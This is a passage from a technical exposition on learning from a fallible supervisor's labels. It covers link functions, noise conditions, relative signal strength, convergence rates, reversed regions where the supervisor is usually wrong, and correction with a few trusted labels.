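If every solution is simply correct or incorrect, and the features record everything about it, η_T is always 0 or 1. The link function then takes only the values g(0) and g(1), so the supervisor's accuracy is g(1) on every correct solution and 1 − g(0) on every incorrect one. Accuracy can differ between the two classes, but it can't fall with difficulty within either class.

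A single link function g cannot describe the supervisor who is right on 95% of easy problems and 65% of hard ones. On correct solutions, η_S is 0.95 if the problem is easy and 0.65 if it is hard. Since η_T is 1 in both cases, g(1) would have to equal both numbers. Diochnos sorts noise models by whether errors occur completely at random, depend only on the true label, or also depend on the item. When every solution is definitely correct or incorrect, a single link function rules out errors that depend on the item, so they cannot vary with difficulty. Giving each band of difficulty its own link function would avoid the contradiction, but finding those functions requires trusted labels.

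Cai and Wei's inequality is less restrictive than the link function. The true signal |η_T − 1/2| is now 1/2 on every problem, so the floor C·|η_T − 1/2|^γ becomes a constant. Accuracy may vary as long as it stays at least C/2^γ above 1/2. The exponent γ no longer has a meaning of its own, because different pairs of γ and C give the same floor. For example, a supervisor whose accuracy never drops below 60% meets the condition with γ = 1 and C = 0.2, and equally with γ = 3 and C = 0.8.

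Error rates that vary but stay at least a fixed distance below 1/2 are known as Massart noise, or bounded noise. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) describes this as a realistic generalisation of flipping labels at a constant rate. When flips are equally likely for both labels, the guarantee from Cannings and colleagues reduces to a simpler one that Menon and colleagues proved. The excess error on the true labels is at most the excess error on the supervisor's labels divided by 2a_min − 1, where a_min is the supervisor's lowest accuracy on any problem. The excess error therefore grows by a factor of at most 5 if the lowest accuracy is 60%, and at most 50 if it is 51%.

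Does accuracy stay above 1/2 when errors are hidden? Imagine a supervisor with time to check 20 lines of a proof, chosen at random, who passes the proof unless one of those lines is wrong. Correct proofs always pass. An incorrect proof with a single bad line fails with probability 20 divided by its length. If half of all proofs are incorrect, the results are:

| Length of proof | Accuracy on correct proofs | Accuracy on incorrect proofs | Overall accuracy |
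|---|---|---|---|
| 25 lines | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 40 lines | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 100 lines | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Overall accuracy never falls below 50%, however long the proofs are. But the supervisor usually passes incorrect proofs longer than 40 lines, so these proofs are all in the reversed region. Accuracy pooled over correct and incorrect solutions can therefore stay at or above 50% even when sign agreement fails for half of the problems.

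This supervisor's labels still contain information. A correct 100-line proof always passes and an incorrect one passes 80% of the time, so a student with enough labels could tell them apart by their pass rates. But the student would have to know that an 80% pass rate means "incorrect", and it can't learn that from the supervisor's labels alone.

Definite truths also conflict with the assumption that η_T is smooth. The values of η_T for a correct and an incorrect solution differ by 1, however similar the solutions are. With β = 1, smoothness therefore requires every correct solution to be at least 1/C away from every incorrect one, where C is the smoothness constant. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) similarly reports that, on the items that actually occur, a definite classifier with a margin around its boundary is equivalent to a smooth one with β = 1. *Computationally lightweight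 classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) assumes that probabilities change gradually where classes overlap, and that classes are a known minimum distance apart where they don't.

Hidden errors make such a gap unlikely. Changing one plus sign to a minus sign can make a correct proof incorrect while leaving almost every feature of the text unchanged. If the problems include both versions, a useful gap would need features that put them far apart, and computing those features would amount to checking the proof.

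### What the student can see

η_S and η_T both depend on the student's features. If those features only summarize each solution, for example by its topic and length, η_T is the proportion p of correct solutions among those with the same summary. η_T can then lie strictly between 0 and 1, even though each solution is either correct or incorrect. Coarser features can also make η_T smooth, since p may change gradually from one summary to the next.

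Suppose that the supervisor is right with probability a on every solution with a given summary, whether it is correct or not. The formula for constant flips then applies to each summary separately:

η_S − 1/2 = (2a − 1)(p − 1/2).

The link function is restored if a depends only on how close p is to 1/2. For instance, suppose the supervisor's accuracy on solutions with the same summary equals the proportion that have the more common label. If 90% are correct, or 90% are incorrect, the supervisor is right 90% of the time, and if the split is 60 to 40, the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The supervisor's signal is then 2(p − 1/2)², which fits the model exactly with γ = 2 and C = 2. So accuracy that falls with difficulty can produce a γ above 1, provided that the solutions the supervisor finds hard are also the ones whose summaries are weak predictors of correctness. With two features and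 β = 1, a million of this supervisor's labels are about as useful as 25,000 trusted ones, allowing for C.

Accuracy that falls with difficulty often will not fit a model that requires an increasing link function. Suppose 95% of solutions on a hard topic are correct and the supervisor's accuracy there is 55%, while 60% of solutions on an easy topic are correct and the supervisor's accuracy there is 95%. Then η_S, the probability that the supervisor labels a solution correct, is 0.545 on the hard topic and 0.59 on the easy one. This reverses the true order of the topics, which an increasing link function cannot do. Sign agreement still holds, because the supervisor's accuracy is above 1/2 on both topics.

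Without a link function, the student can still decide which label is likelier but not much more. Menon and colleagues show that, when flips are equally likely for both labels, η_T exceeds a threshold t exactly when η_S exceeds t + ν(x)(1 − 2t), where ν(x) is the supervisor's error rate. The threshold for η_S does not depend on the error rate when t = 1/2, but it does for any other t. For example, if the student should pass only solutions that are at least 90% likely to be correct, the threshold for η_S is 0.86 where the supervisor errs 5% of the time and 0.62 where the supervisor errs 35% of the time.

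Coarser features can also make the student more accurate. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* covers the case of an expert who may be wrong but always gives the same answer to the same question. If the features record everything, such an expert is either always right or always wrong on each solution, so all of the expert's mistakes lie in the reversed region. Suppose 100 incorrect solutions have the same summary and the expert passes 20 of them. A student that sees every detail, and has enough labels to learn them all, will copy the 20 mistakes. A student that sees only the summary learns that the expert fails 80% of these solutions, and so correctly rejects all 100.

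In other cases, the improvement is only in how errors are counted. If 70% of the 100-line proofs are correct, the supervisor who checks 20 lines passes 94% of all 100-line proofs. A student that sees only the length learns to pass every 100-line proof. This is the best possible rule given the length, so the excess error is zero and sign agreement holds. A student that sees the whole text and learns the supervisor's more likely answer also passes every proof, because even the incorrect ones usually pass. Both students are wrong on 30% of the proofs, but a perfect rule exists for the student that sees the text, so its mistakes count as an excess error of 30 percentage points.

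A guarantee about excess error can therefore be true but nearly useless if the features are poor. But the student learns faster with fewer features, so a coarse summary quickly gets it to modest accuracy. Rich features raise the best possible accuracy, but they also come closer to determining the right answer, and the assumptions that made a fallible supervisor useful are then more likely to fail. This is a problem if we want the student to outperform its supervisor by using information the supervisor misses.

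### Weak teachers

Urner and colleagues built an early version of the near-tie view in 2012. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) summarises their model as one in which the weak teacher errs more in regions where similar examples have different labels. Each item in such a region can still have a definite label, as a proof does. It is hard because a supervisor who judges by resemblance sees something close to a tie.

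The learner in this model gets a random sample with the weak teacher's labels and may also ask an expert for the correct label of any item it chooses. Urner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the weak labels reduce the number of expert labels the learner needs. Intuitively, the learner can trust the weak teacher in the uniform regions and save the expert for the mixed ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes a similar strategy. Its method sends reliable experts the "boundary samples", whose best label it couldn't identify from the noisy data.

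Menon and colleagues study a related model in which a score determines how hard each item is. In their simplest example, a solution is correct exactly when its score is positive, and the supervisor's error rate is highest near zero. Because η_T is always 0 or 1 while the supervisor's accuracy varies, η_S can't be a function of η_T. But if the supervisor is equally likely to flip either label, and the probability of a flip is always below one half, η_S still rises with the score. The score then replaces η_T as the input to the link function, and the student can learn from the supervisor's labels which side of zero each solution's score is on.

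All of these models put the supervisor's errors near a boundary, but hidden errors can occur elsewhere. Suppose that many solutions rely on the same attractive but invalid shortcut, and the supervisor passes all of them. These solutions resemble one another and are all incorrect, so their region is completely uniform. A learner that trusts weak labels in uniform regions would accept the passes and use its expert labels elsewhere. The learner in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* could in principle catch these errors, because it trains a separate classifier to predict where the weak labeller and the expert disagree, and relies on the weak labeller only where the classifier predicts agreement. But that classifier needs expert labels from the regions where the supervisor fails, and the weak labels don't show where those regions are.

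### Which accuracy curves fit

The table below compares four accuracy curves. Accuracy is the probability a that the supervisor reports the true label. It is the same for both labels, so the supervisor's signal is again 2a − 1 times the true one. In the last column, accuracy depends only on how close η_T is to 1/2.

| Accuracy as problems get harder | Single link function, definite truth | Sign agreement, definite truth | Cai and Wei's floor, definite truth | If the hard problems are near-ties |
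|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, above 1/2 (random classification noise) | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three hold, with γ = 1 |
| Falls, but stays a fixed distance above 1/2 (Massart noise) | No | Yes | Yes | All three hold, with γ = 1 |
| Falls to 1/2 | No | Yes, until accuracy reaches 1/2 | No | All three hold, with γ above 1, if 2a − 1 shrinks like a power of the true signal |
| Falls below 1/2 | No | No | No | None holds |

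The errors of the supervisor with halved log-odds count as Massart noise here, even though agreement with an independent expert falls to 50%, because flipping 25% of the true labels at a tie and fewer elsewhere would produce the same η_S. The Tsybakov low noise condition covers accuracy that does fall to 1/2. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* explains that under this condition the error rate approaches 1/2 at a polynomial rate as items approach the boundary. Learning may still be possible when accuracy falls in this way, at a rate that depends on how rare the hardest problems are.

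Whether accuracy levels off at 1/2 or keeps falling depends partly on how people behave, and standard models of human answers disagree about this. Chew and colleagues mention two traditions that give each item a difficulty. In GLAD, a model of crowdsourced labels, the log-odds of a right answer are the annotator's ability divided by the item's difficulty. The accuracy of an annotator with ability 2 is 88% at difficulty 1, 62% at difficulty 4 and 52% at difficulty 20, and it never drops below 50%. In the simplest model from item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests, the log-odds are ability *minus* difficulty. With the same ability, accuracy is 88% at difficulty 0 and 62% at difficulty 1.5, but 27% at difficulty 3.

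Test designers often add a floor to that second formula to allow for lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question the floor would be 1/2, which makes sense for a person who guesses when stuck. But a supervisor who passes every proof in which they find no error isn't guessing, so their accuracy on incorrect proofs can fall toward zero.

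## What can be learned when accuracy sinks to chance or below it?

Cai and Wei's floor excludes any supervisor whose accuracy falls to 1/2 on problems with a definite correct answer. This seems too strict for a supervisor who does no better than chance on only the hardest 1% of problems, because a student could still learn from the labels on the other 99%. Zhu and colleagues instead measure the supervisor's signal on each problem separately, and their guarantees depend on how many problems have little signal.

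### Relative signal strength

For two labels, the *relative signal strength* of a problem is

r(x) = (η_S(x) − 1/2) / (η_T(x) − 1/2),

set to 0 when the ratio is negative. It is the fraction of the true signal that survives in the supervisor's labels. If η_T is 0.9 and η_S is 0.7, r is 0.5. If η_S is 0.45 instead, the supervisor's likelier answer is wrong and r is 0. On an exact tie, r is infinite by convention, since no answer to a tied problem adds to the excess error. In these terms, Cai and Wei's floor requires r to be at least C·|η_T − 1/2|^(γ−1) on every problem.

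When the truth is definite, the supervisor's signal on a problem is 2a(x) − 1 times the true signal, as with constant flips, so r = 2a(x) − 1 wherever the accuracy a(x) is at least 1/2. A supervisor who is right 95% of the time on a problem has r = 0.9 there, and one who is right 65% of the time has r = 0.3. Any accuracy of 1/2 or less gives r = 0.

With K possible labels, η_S and η_T each become a list of K probabilities. Take a label j and find how far it trails the leading label in the supervisor's list, then divide by how far it trails the leading label in the true list. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios:

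r(x) = min over j of (max_i η_S,i − η_S,j) / (max_i η_T,i − η_T,j), with 0/0 counted as infinite.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the second of three labels is certainly right, and the supervisor gives the three labels with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The supervisor's probability for the first label is 0.3 below that for the second, and the third is 0.5 below, while in the true probabilities both are 1 below. So r is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. When one label is certainly right, r is how often the supervisor gives that label minus how often it gives the most common wrong label, or 0 if the difference is negative.

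A supervisor whose probabilities are closer to the true ones can still have the weaker signal. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. One supervisor swaps the first and third, giving 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05, and another gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The second is much closer to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ (0.028 against 0.32). Yet the first has a slightly stronger signal, with an r of 0.69 against 0.67, because only the best label's lead over the others matters for choosing it.

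### From the supervisor's labels to the truth

A student that trains on the supervisor's labels becomes good at predicting those labels. Let E_S be its excess error on them, meaning how much more often it disagrees with them than the best possible predictor of them does. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for every classifier and every positive κ,

true excess error ≤ (share of problems with r ≤ κ) + E_S/κ.

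The proof splits the problems at κ. Where r is at most κ, we count every problem as a full error, which adds at most the share of such problems to the student's true excess error. Where r is above κ, it is positive, so the same answer is best for the supervisor's labels and for the truth. If the student gives the other answer, it adds |2η_T − 1| to its true excess error and |2η_S − 1| to its excess error on the supervisor's labels. By the definition of r, the second amount is at least κ times the first. The true excess error from these mistakes is therefore at most 1/κ times their excess error on the supervisor's labels, which totals at most E_S. Adding the two parts gives the inequality. The same argument works for K labels, with the student's answer as the label j in the definition of r.

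Suppose that difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every problem has a definite answer, and accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% on the easiest problems to 50% on the hardest, so that a(h) = 1 − h/2. Then r = 1 − h, and the share of problems with r ≤ κ is κ. The right-hand side becomes κ + E_S/κ, which has its minimum of 2√E_S at κ = √E_S. A student within 1% of the best possible prediction of the supervisor's labels is therefore guaranteed a true error of at most 20%. To lower that guarantee to 2%, E_S has to fall to 0.01%.

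Two imperfect students show why the guarantee is so much weaker than the student's record on the labels. A perfect student would disagree with 25% of this supervisor's labels. A student who is wrong on the hardest 10% of problems disagrees with 25.5%, and one who is wrong on the easiest 6% disagrees with 30.8%, so the first looks better although it makes more mistakes. Diochnos explains that flipping labels at a constant rate preserves the expected ordering of classifiers, but here the supervisor's accuracy varies, so the ordering is not preserved. The perfect student still comes first, and enough labels will identify it, but mistakes on the hardest problems barely increase disagreement with the labels.

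### Training as if the labels were clean

The simplest way to train is to ignore the supervisor's errors altogether. The student picks, from some class of candidate classifiers, the one that disagrees with the fewest supervisor labels. Zhu and colleagues show that its expected true excess error is at most

(share of problems with r ≤ κ) + (1/κ)·√(V/n_S),

leaving out constants and logarithms. V measures how flexible the class is. For two labels it is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of problems that the candidates can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries between two classes in a plane, V is 3.

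The theorem assumes that the class contains the best rule for predicting the supervisor's labels. If every problem has a definite right answer and the supervisor is right more often than not on each one, this rule is always right, so the class must contain a perfect rule. If the supervisor's likelier answer is sometimes wrong, the class must contain a rule that makes the same mistakes. When the class doesn't contain the best rule, E_S levels off above zero, and the inequality magnifies the remaining error. With the straight-line accuracy curve, a class that can't get E_S below 1% can't get a guarantee below 20%.

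A very flexible class causes a different problem. If V is as large as n_S, the bound guarantees nothing, and a large neural network can memorise the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend learning features without labels first and then fitting a simple linear classifier to the supervisor's labels. They tested this on a standard set of photographs in ten categories. With half of the training labels replaced by wrong ones chosen at random, the classifier was still right on 99% of new photographs. When half the labels were wrong but the errors depended on the photograph, it was right on 75%. Unlike random errors, errors that depend on the photograph can be concentrated on particular items and outnumber the correct labels there.

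The bound's constants are too large for it to predict a student's actual accuracy. With the constants included, a million labels and V = 10, the bound limits E_S to about 14%. For the straight-line curve, this limits the true error only to 75%, which is higher than the 50% error of tossing a coin. The theorem is more informative about how the error shrinks as the number of labels grows.

To obtain a rate, Zhu and colleagues assume that for some constants C, ρ and ε, and for every positive κ,

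share of problems with r ≤ κ is at most ε + C·κ^ρ.

As κ goes to zero, this leaves the problems on which r is exactly 0, so ε is the share of the reversed region (together with any problems on which the supervisor is exactly at chance). The *signal margin exponent* ρ describes how rare the problems with a weak but positive signal are. A large ρ means that there are very few of them. The bound is now ε + C·κ^ρ + (1/κ)·√(V/n_S). A larger κ raises the second term and lowers the third. They balance when κ is about n_S^(−1/(2+2ρ)), which gives a true excess error of at most about

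ε + n_S^(−ρ/(2+2ρ)).

The student doesn't need to know ρ, ε or κ. It only counts disagreements, and κ appears only in the proof.

### From accuracy curves to rates

When truths are definite, any accuracy curve determines ε and ρ, and the theorem of Zhu and colleagues then gives a rate, though they do not discuss difficulty. For a(h) = 1 − h/2, the share of problems with r ≤ κ is κ, so ε = 0 and ρ = 1. The supervisor is right on 75% of problems on average, but the student's accuracy approaches 100% as labels are added, because the supervisor is right more often than not on every problem except the hardest. The excess error shrinks like n_S^(−1/4), so the student needs sixteen times as many labels to halve it.

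Accuracy can also fall to 50% along other curves, such as 2a − 1 = (1 − h)^p. With p = 3, accuracy drops quickly and stays close to 50% for most of the harder half. With p = 1/3, it remains high for most problems and falls sharply on the hardest ones. The signal r is at most κ when 1 − h is at most κ^(1/p), which holds for a share κ^(1/p) of the problems. So ρ = 1/p, and the rate is n_S^(−1/(2p+2)). The student's limit is 100% for every p, but at p = 3 the exponent is only 1/8, so halving the error takes 256 times as many labels.

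### A faster rate for definite truths

These rates are pessimistic when every problem has a definite right answer. Under the straight-line curve, suppose the student is wrong on a share s of problems. Mistakes on the hardest problems show least in the supervisor's labels, so E_S is smallest when the student errs on exactly the hardest share s. The average signal on those problems is s/2, so E_S is s²/2.

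Only the labels on problems where this student and a perfect one give different answers affect the choice between them. There are about n_S·s such labels, and chance variation in them shifts the difference between the two students' disagreement rates by about √(s/n_S). The flawed student can therefore have the lower disagreement rate only while s²/2 is no larger than roughly √(s/n_S), which means that s is at most about n_S^(−1/3). The general bound is weaker because it allows for chance variation of about √(1/n_S), as if the two students disagreed on every problem.

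For other values of ρ, the same reasoning shows that E_S is at least a constant times s^(1+1/ρ) and that the true error is about n_S^(−ρ/(2+ρ)). When truths are definite, r equals |2η_S − 1| wherever the supervisor is right more than half the time. If ε is also 0, the condition on r is an ordinary margin condition on the supervisor's labels, a condition that *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* credits to Tsybakov.

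Researchers have recently settled the best possible rate under this condition. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, proved that the smallest achievable worst-case excess error on such labels is of the order

(V/n_S)^((1+ρ)/(2+ρ)).

Choosing the candidate with the fewest disagreements gives a guarantee worse by only a logarithmic factor, and whether any method could remove that factor had been an open question for about twenty years. At ρ = 1 the exponent is 2/3. Since E_S is at least s²/2, this confirms that the true error s shrinks like n_S^(−1/3).

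Hanneke and colleagues remove the logarithm by sorting the problems into regions of increasing noise. Their method looks for pairs of candidates that both do well on the labels but disagree on many problems. The labels on those problems must be very noisy, or one of the two candidates would clearly have done worse. The method sets those problems aside, discards weak candidates, and repeats the search among the problems set aside. It returns a candidate that does nearly as well as possible in every region.

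In practice, this method is little better than counting disagreements. It requires the noise exponent as an input, and nobody has shown how to run it efficiently. The guarantee also holds only for very large samples, since for ρ = 1 the proof requires on the order of 10^26 labels for each unit of V. The theorem is useful here because it determines the exponent.

A small construction shows that the exponent for the true error can't be improved either. Suppose the hardest problems make up a share s of all problems, and r = s on each of them. Suppose also that they come in V kinds, each with a definite answer that the student can't infer from the answers to the others. Each kind receives n_S·s/V labels, and the student needs about 1/s² labels per kind to tell which answer the supervisor favours. If s is slightly below (V/n_S)^(1/3), there are too few labels, and the student can do little better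 than guess on all of these problems.

The table compares the two rates. The last column uses the faster one.

| Accuracy curve | Supervisor's average accuracy | ρ | General rate | Rate for definite truths | Labels needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on every problem | 65% | infinite | n_S^(−1/2) | n_S^(−1) | 2 times as many |
| 2a − 1 = (1 − h)^(1/3) | 87.5% | 3 | n_S^(−3/8) | n_S^(−3/5) | 3 times as many |
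| 2a − 1 = 1 − h | 75% | 1 | n_S^(−1/4) | n_S^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 2a − 1 = (1 − h)³ | 62.5% | 1/3 | n_S^(−1/8) | n_S^(−1/7) | 128 times as many |

The supervisor who is right 65% of the time on every problem is less accurate on average than the one in the second row, but the student's error eventually shrinks faster with the 65% supervisor, because no problem has a signal below 0.3. Problems that the supervisor gets right about half the time slow the student down far more than a moderate error rate on every problem does.

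The faster rates rely on each problem having a definite true answer. If η_T and η_S are both 0.51, r is 1, but the labels are almost coin tosses. The student then gets noisy labels even where the supervisor loses none of the true signal, and a condition on r alone no longer limits how many problems have noisy labels.

### Accuracy below one half

Now let accuracy fall further, to 30% on the hardest problems, so that a(h) = 1 − 0.7h and the supervisor's average is 65%. Accuracy is below 1/2 when h exceeds 0.714, so the supervisor's likelier answer is wrong on the hardest 28.6% of problems (the reversed region). A student that learns to predict the supervisor's labels as well as possible gets every problem in this region wrong and the rest right. Adding more supervisor labels therefore brings its accuracy closer to 71.4% but doesn't correct the errors in the reversed region.

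The student is more accurate than its supervisor on the easier problems and less accurate on the harder ones. Up to a difficulty of h = 0.714, the supervisor is right 75% of the time on average and the student is always right. Above that, the supervisor is right 40% of the time on average and the student is always wrong. Like a majority vote, the student drops the supervisor's minority answers, which are wrong on the easier problems but right on the harder ones.

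The supervisor's average accuracy is a poor guide to where the student ends up:

| Supervisor's accuracy | Average | Student's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 51% on every problem | 51% | 100% |
| 1 − 0.5h | 75% | 100% |
| 1 − 0.6h | 70% | 83% |
| 1 − 0.7h | 65% | 71% |
| 1 − 0.9h | 55% | 56% |
| 100% on 40% of problems, 45% on the rest | 67% | 40% |

In the last row, the student ends up 27 percentage points below its supervisor. The supervisor is only slightly worse than chance on the harder problems, but with enough labels the student learns the wrong answer to all of them. If the supervisor's accuracy on those problems rose from 45% to 55%, the student's limiting accuracy would jump from 40% to 100%. With a finite number of labels the change is more gradual, because a student can't easily tell 45% from 55%.

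Theorems about label noise often use a weaker condition than sign agreement. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires only the first of Cannings and colleagues' two conditions, that the two error probabilities add up to less than 1 on every problem. The labels are then informative about each problem, not only on average, but there can still be a reversed region. The supervisor who checks 20 lines of a 100-line proof meets this condition, since the error probabilities are 0 and 0.8.

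### Two worlds with the same labels

To see whether a more sophisticated student could avoid the mistakes in the reversed region, we can compare two worlds where the supervisor gives the same labels and only the right answers differ. World A is the one just described, where the supervisor's accuracy is 1 − 0.7h. In world B, the right answers to the hardest 28.6% of problems are the opposite of those in world A. The supervisor's accuracy in world B falls to 50% at h = 0.714 and then rises to 70% at h = 1.

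The student receives the same labels in both worlds, so it can't tell from them which world it is in. Any answer it gives to a hard problem is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on hard problems, as a share of all problems, add up to 28.6% across the two worlds. In at least one world, the rate is therefore 14.3% or more, however many labels the supervisor provides.

With K labels there are K worlds. The supervisor always gives the first label on the hard problems, and a different label is right in each world. Any answer is right in only one of the K worlds, so a student's average error over the worlds is ε(K−1)/K. Zhu and colleagues use this argument to prove that, if a share ε of problems may have r at or below κ, no method that uses only supervisor labels can guarantee an expected excess error below

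ε(K−1)/K + c·(1/κ)·√(1/n_S), for some constant c.

The second term comes from the remaining problems, where a weak signal slows learning. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it matches the second term of the upper bound for training as if the labels were clean. The constants are far apart, however, and at a million labels the two terms differ by a factor of about 100,000.

The first terms differ too. With two labels, a student that copies the supervisor's likelier answers may err on a share ε of the problems, while the lower bound is ε/2. Copying produces 28.6% errors in world A and none in world B. Tossing a coin on the hard problems produces 14.3% in both, the lowest possible worst-case error rate, but the student would have to know which problems are hard. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the construction behind their lower bound, which reveals the difficult region to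 the student, whereas ordinary training does not. The gap narrows as the number of labels K grows, and with ten labels and the same ε, the lower bound is 25.7%.

The argument assumes that both worlds are possible. Someone who was sure that accuracy never rises with difficulty could rule out world B, find the point where the supervisor's labels look like coin tosses, and reverse the labels on harder problems. Someone with trusted labels on a few hard problems could also tell the two worlds apart. Both methods need information that the supervisor's labels do not contain.

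### More than two labels

With two labels, learning fails when the supervisor's accuracy falls to 1/2, but with more labels that point can be much lower. Suppose the supervisor picks one of ten answers to a question, is right 19% of the time, and gives each of the nine wrong answers 9% of the time. Most labels are wrong, but the right answer is still the most frequent, so a student that learns the most frequent answer is always right. Here r is 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.1, the same as for a supervisor who is right 55% of the time with two labels.

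Zhu and colleagues work out when immunity, the property that lets a student ignore the supervisor's errors, holds for K possible labels, where K can be any number. When each problem has one definite right answer, immunity holds exactly when the supervisor gives that answer more often than any single wrong one on every problem. The accuracy this requires depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the wrong answers, any accuracy above 1/K is enough. If they all fall on the same wrong answer, perhaps because of a common misconception, accuracy must exceed 1/2.

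The same accuracy curve can therefore imply different limits for the student, depending on the number of labels and how the errors are spread. If a(h) = 1 − 0.9h, the supervisor's average accuracy is 55%. With two labels, the student's limit is 56%. With ten labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, r = 1 − h and the student's limit is 100%. The rate is then the same as with two labels and a(h) = 1 − h/2.

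What a student learns can therefore depend on whether the supervisor answers questions or marks proposed answers. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the supervisor chooses the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. A student that trains on these answers learns the right one. Now suppose the supervisor instead marks proposed answers, passing only those that match the answer they would have chosen. The supervisor passes a correct proposal only 40% of the time, so correct proposals are in the reversed region. A student that learns the supervisor's more likely verdict on each proposal rejects them all, right or wrong.

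Zhu and colleagues tested the threshold for evenly spread errors on images of handwritten digits, which have ten labels. They replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and trained a small neural network. Its accuracy on new digits was 91% when 80% of the training labels were wrong, and 85% when 85% were wrong. Accuracy fell to 9% when 90% were wrong, the point at which each of the ten labels is equally likely whatever the digit. A weak signal that is enough with unlimited data may not be enough in a small sample. In a two-label simulation with only 400 training points, accuracy began to decline before the threshold of 50%. With 45% of the labels flipped, it averaged 83% over five runs, compared with 92% for clean labels, and was 60% in one run.

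*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) offers another way to derive the threshold. Label noise multiplies the part of its training objective that depends on the true labels by 1 − Σe_j, where e_j is the chance that a different label turns into label j. If a share ν of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K−1 labels, each e_j is ν/(K−1), and the factor is 1 − Kν/(K−1). This factor is positive when ν is below (K−1)/K, which is 90% for ten labels.

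When the truth is not definite, a supervisor's most frequent label may not be the best answer, even if the supervisor reports each true label more often than any single wrong one. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When label 1 is true, the supervisor reports it 60% of the time, label 2 30% of the time and label 3 10% of the time. When label 2 or 3 is true, the supervisor is right 80% of the time and reports each of the other two labels 10% of the time. Overall, the supervisor reports label 1 with probability 0.30, label 2 with probability 0.425 and label 3 with probability 0.275. Label 2 is therefore the most frequent, although label 1 is the best answer.

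Zhu and colleagues prove that immunity holds for every possible η_T only if, on each problem, the supervisor's accuracy is the same whichever label is true, it exceeds 1/K, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Accuracy can still be lower on harder problems. The errors must be spread evenly because, when the true probabilities are almost tied, even a slight preference for one wrong label can make that label the supervisor's most likely answer. With two labels there is only one wrong label, so the condition reduces to equal flip rates below 1/2.

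Immunity applies to the best rule for the supervisor's labels, which a student may fail to find. Many training methods, such as logistic regression, fit a formula for the probabilities instead of minimizing disagreements with the labels. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) analyses such methods for linear models. With two possible labels, the student can learn the right classifier even if its formula for the probabilities is wrong, but with three or more, an arbitrarily small mistake in the formula can lead it to the wrong classifier however much data it has. Training on the majority label for each item removes the problem as the number of labels per item grows, provided the most likely label is the right one.

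The rates also leave out computing time. With two labels flipped at a constant rate, there are efficient algorithms for learning a linear classifier. For more than two labels, *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) cites a recent proof about the broad class of algorithms that use the data only through averages. No efficient algorithm in this class can learn linear classifiers from randomly flipped labels for every distribution of problems. Additional assumptions about the distribution can make the task feasible.

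## How can a few trusted labels correct the distortion?

A student that has only the supervisor's labels can't tell whether some of the answers the supervisor is more likely to give are wrong. As a practical consequence, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes, no method consistently beats simply training on the source labels when no others are available. Trusted labels can show whether such errors exist. The student may also need far fewer of them than it would need to learn the task from scratch, because it has already learned part of the task from the supervisor's labels.

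### A supervisor who passes too much

Suppose a supervisor passes 90% of the correct solutions to hard problems, but also 70% of the incorrect ones. Then

η_S(x) = 0.9·η_T(x) + 0.7·(1 − η_T(x)) = 0.7 + 0.2·η_T(x).

Whatever η_T is, the supervisor is more likely than not to pass each hard solution. The hard solutions that are probably incorrect therefore all fall in the reversed region, and a student that learns the supervisor's more likely verdict passes every hard solution.

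The supervisor's pass rate still rises with η_T, and it is above 80% exactly when η_T is above 1/2. A student that passed a solution only when this rate was above 80%, rather than 50%, would match the Bayes classifier on every hard problem.

The student needs many supervisor labels to tell whether a pass rate is above or below 80%. If the true rate is 70% or 90%, it differs from the threshold by 0.1, while an average of k labels has a standard deviation of about 0.4/√k. The student therefore needs about 64 labels on similar solutions to make the difference twice the standard deviation. But if every solution is definitely correct or incorrect, and the student has already separated those with a 90% pass rate from those with a 70% rate, it needs only one trusted label from each group to tell which group is correct.

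The correction fails if the supervisor passes incorrect solutions more often than correct ones. If a supervisor passes 70% of correct hard solutions and 90% of incorrect ones, perhaps because the incorrect ones come from someone skilled at sounding convincing, then η_S = 0.9 − 0.2·η_T. The pass rate falls as η_T rises, so the solutions above any threshold are the ones less likely to be correct.

### A separate link function for each band of difficulty

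Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, developed a general theory of such corrections. A decision tree divides the feature space into L cells by comparing one feature at a time with a fixed value, for example by separating proofs longer than 40 lines from shorter ones. In each cell ℓ the supervisor has a separate link function g_ℓ, which satisfies

|η_S(x) − g_ℓ(η_T(x))| ≤ Δ for every x in the cell, and

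(g_ℓ(z) − g_ℓ(1/2)) / (z − 1/2) ≥ m for every z other than 1/2.

The *misfit* Δ limits how far the supervisor can deviate from the link function. The *slope floor* m is the lowest rate at which the link function rises away from its value at 1/2. That value, g_ℓ(1/2), is the right threshold for the cell, and it doesn't have to be 1/2. In the example above, the threshold is 0.8, m is 0.2 and Δ is 0.

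One of Reeve and colleagues' examples is close to ours. A tax agency screens all returns with a simple procedure and fully audits a small random sample. The screening flags are the supervisor labels, and the audit results are the trusted labels. A single link function describes the screening if the probabilities of flagging a fraudulent return and of flagging an honest one each depend on the features only through η_T. If those probabilities also depend on profession or income, the agency can use a separate cell for each group.

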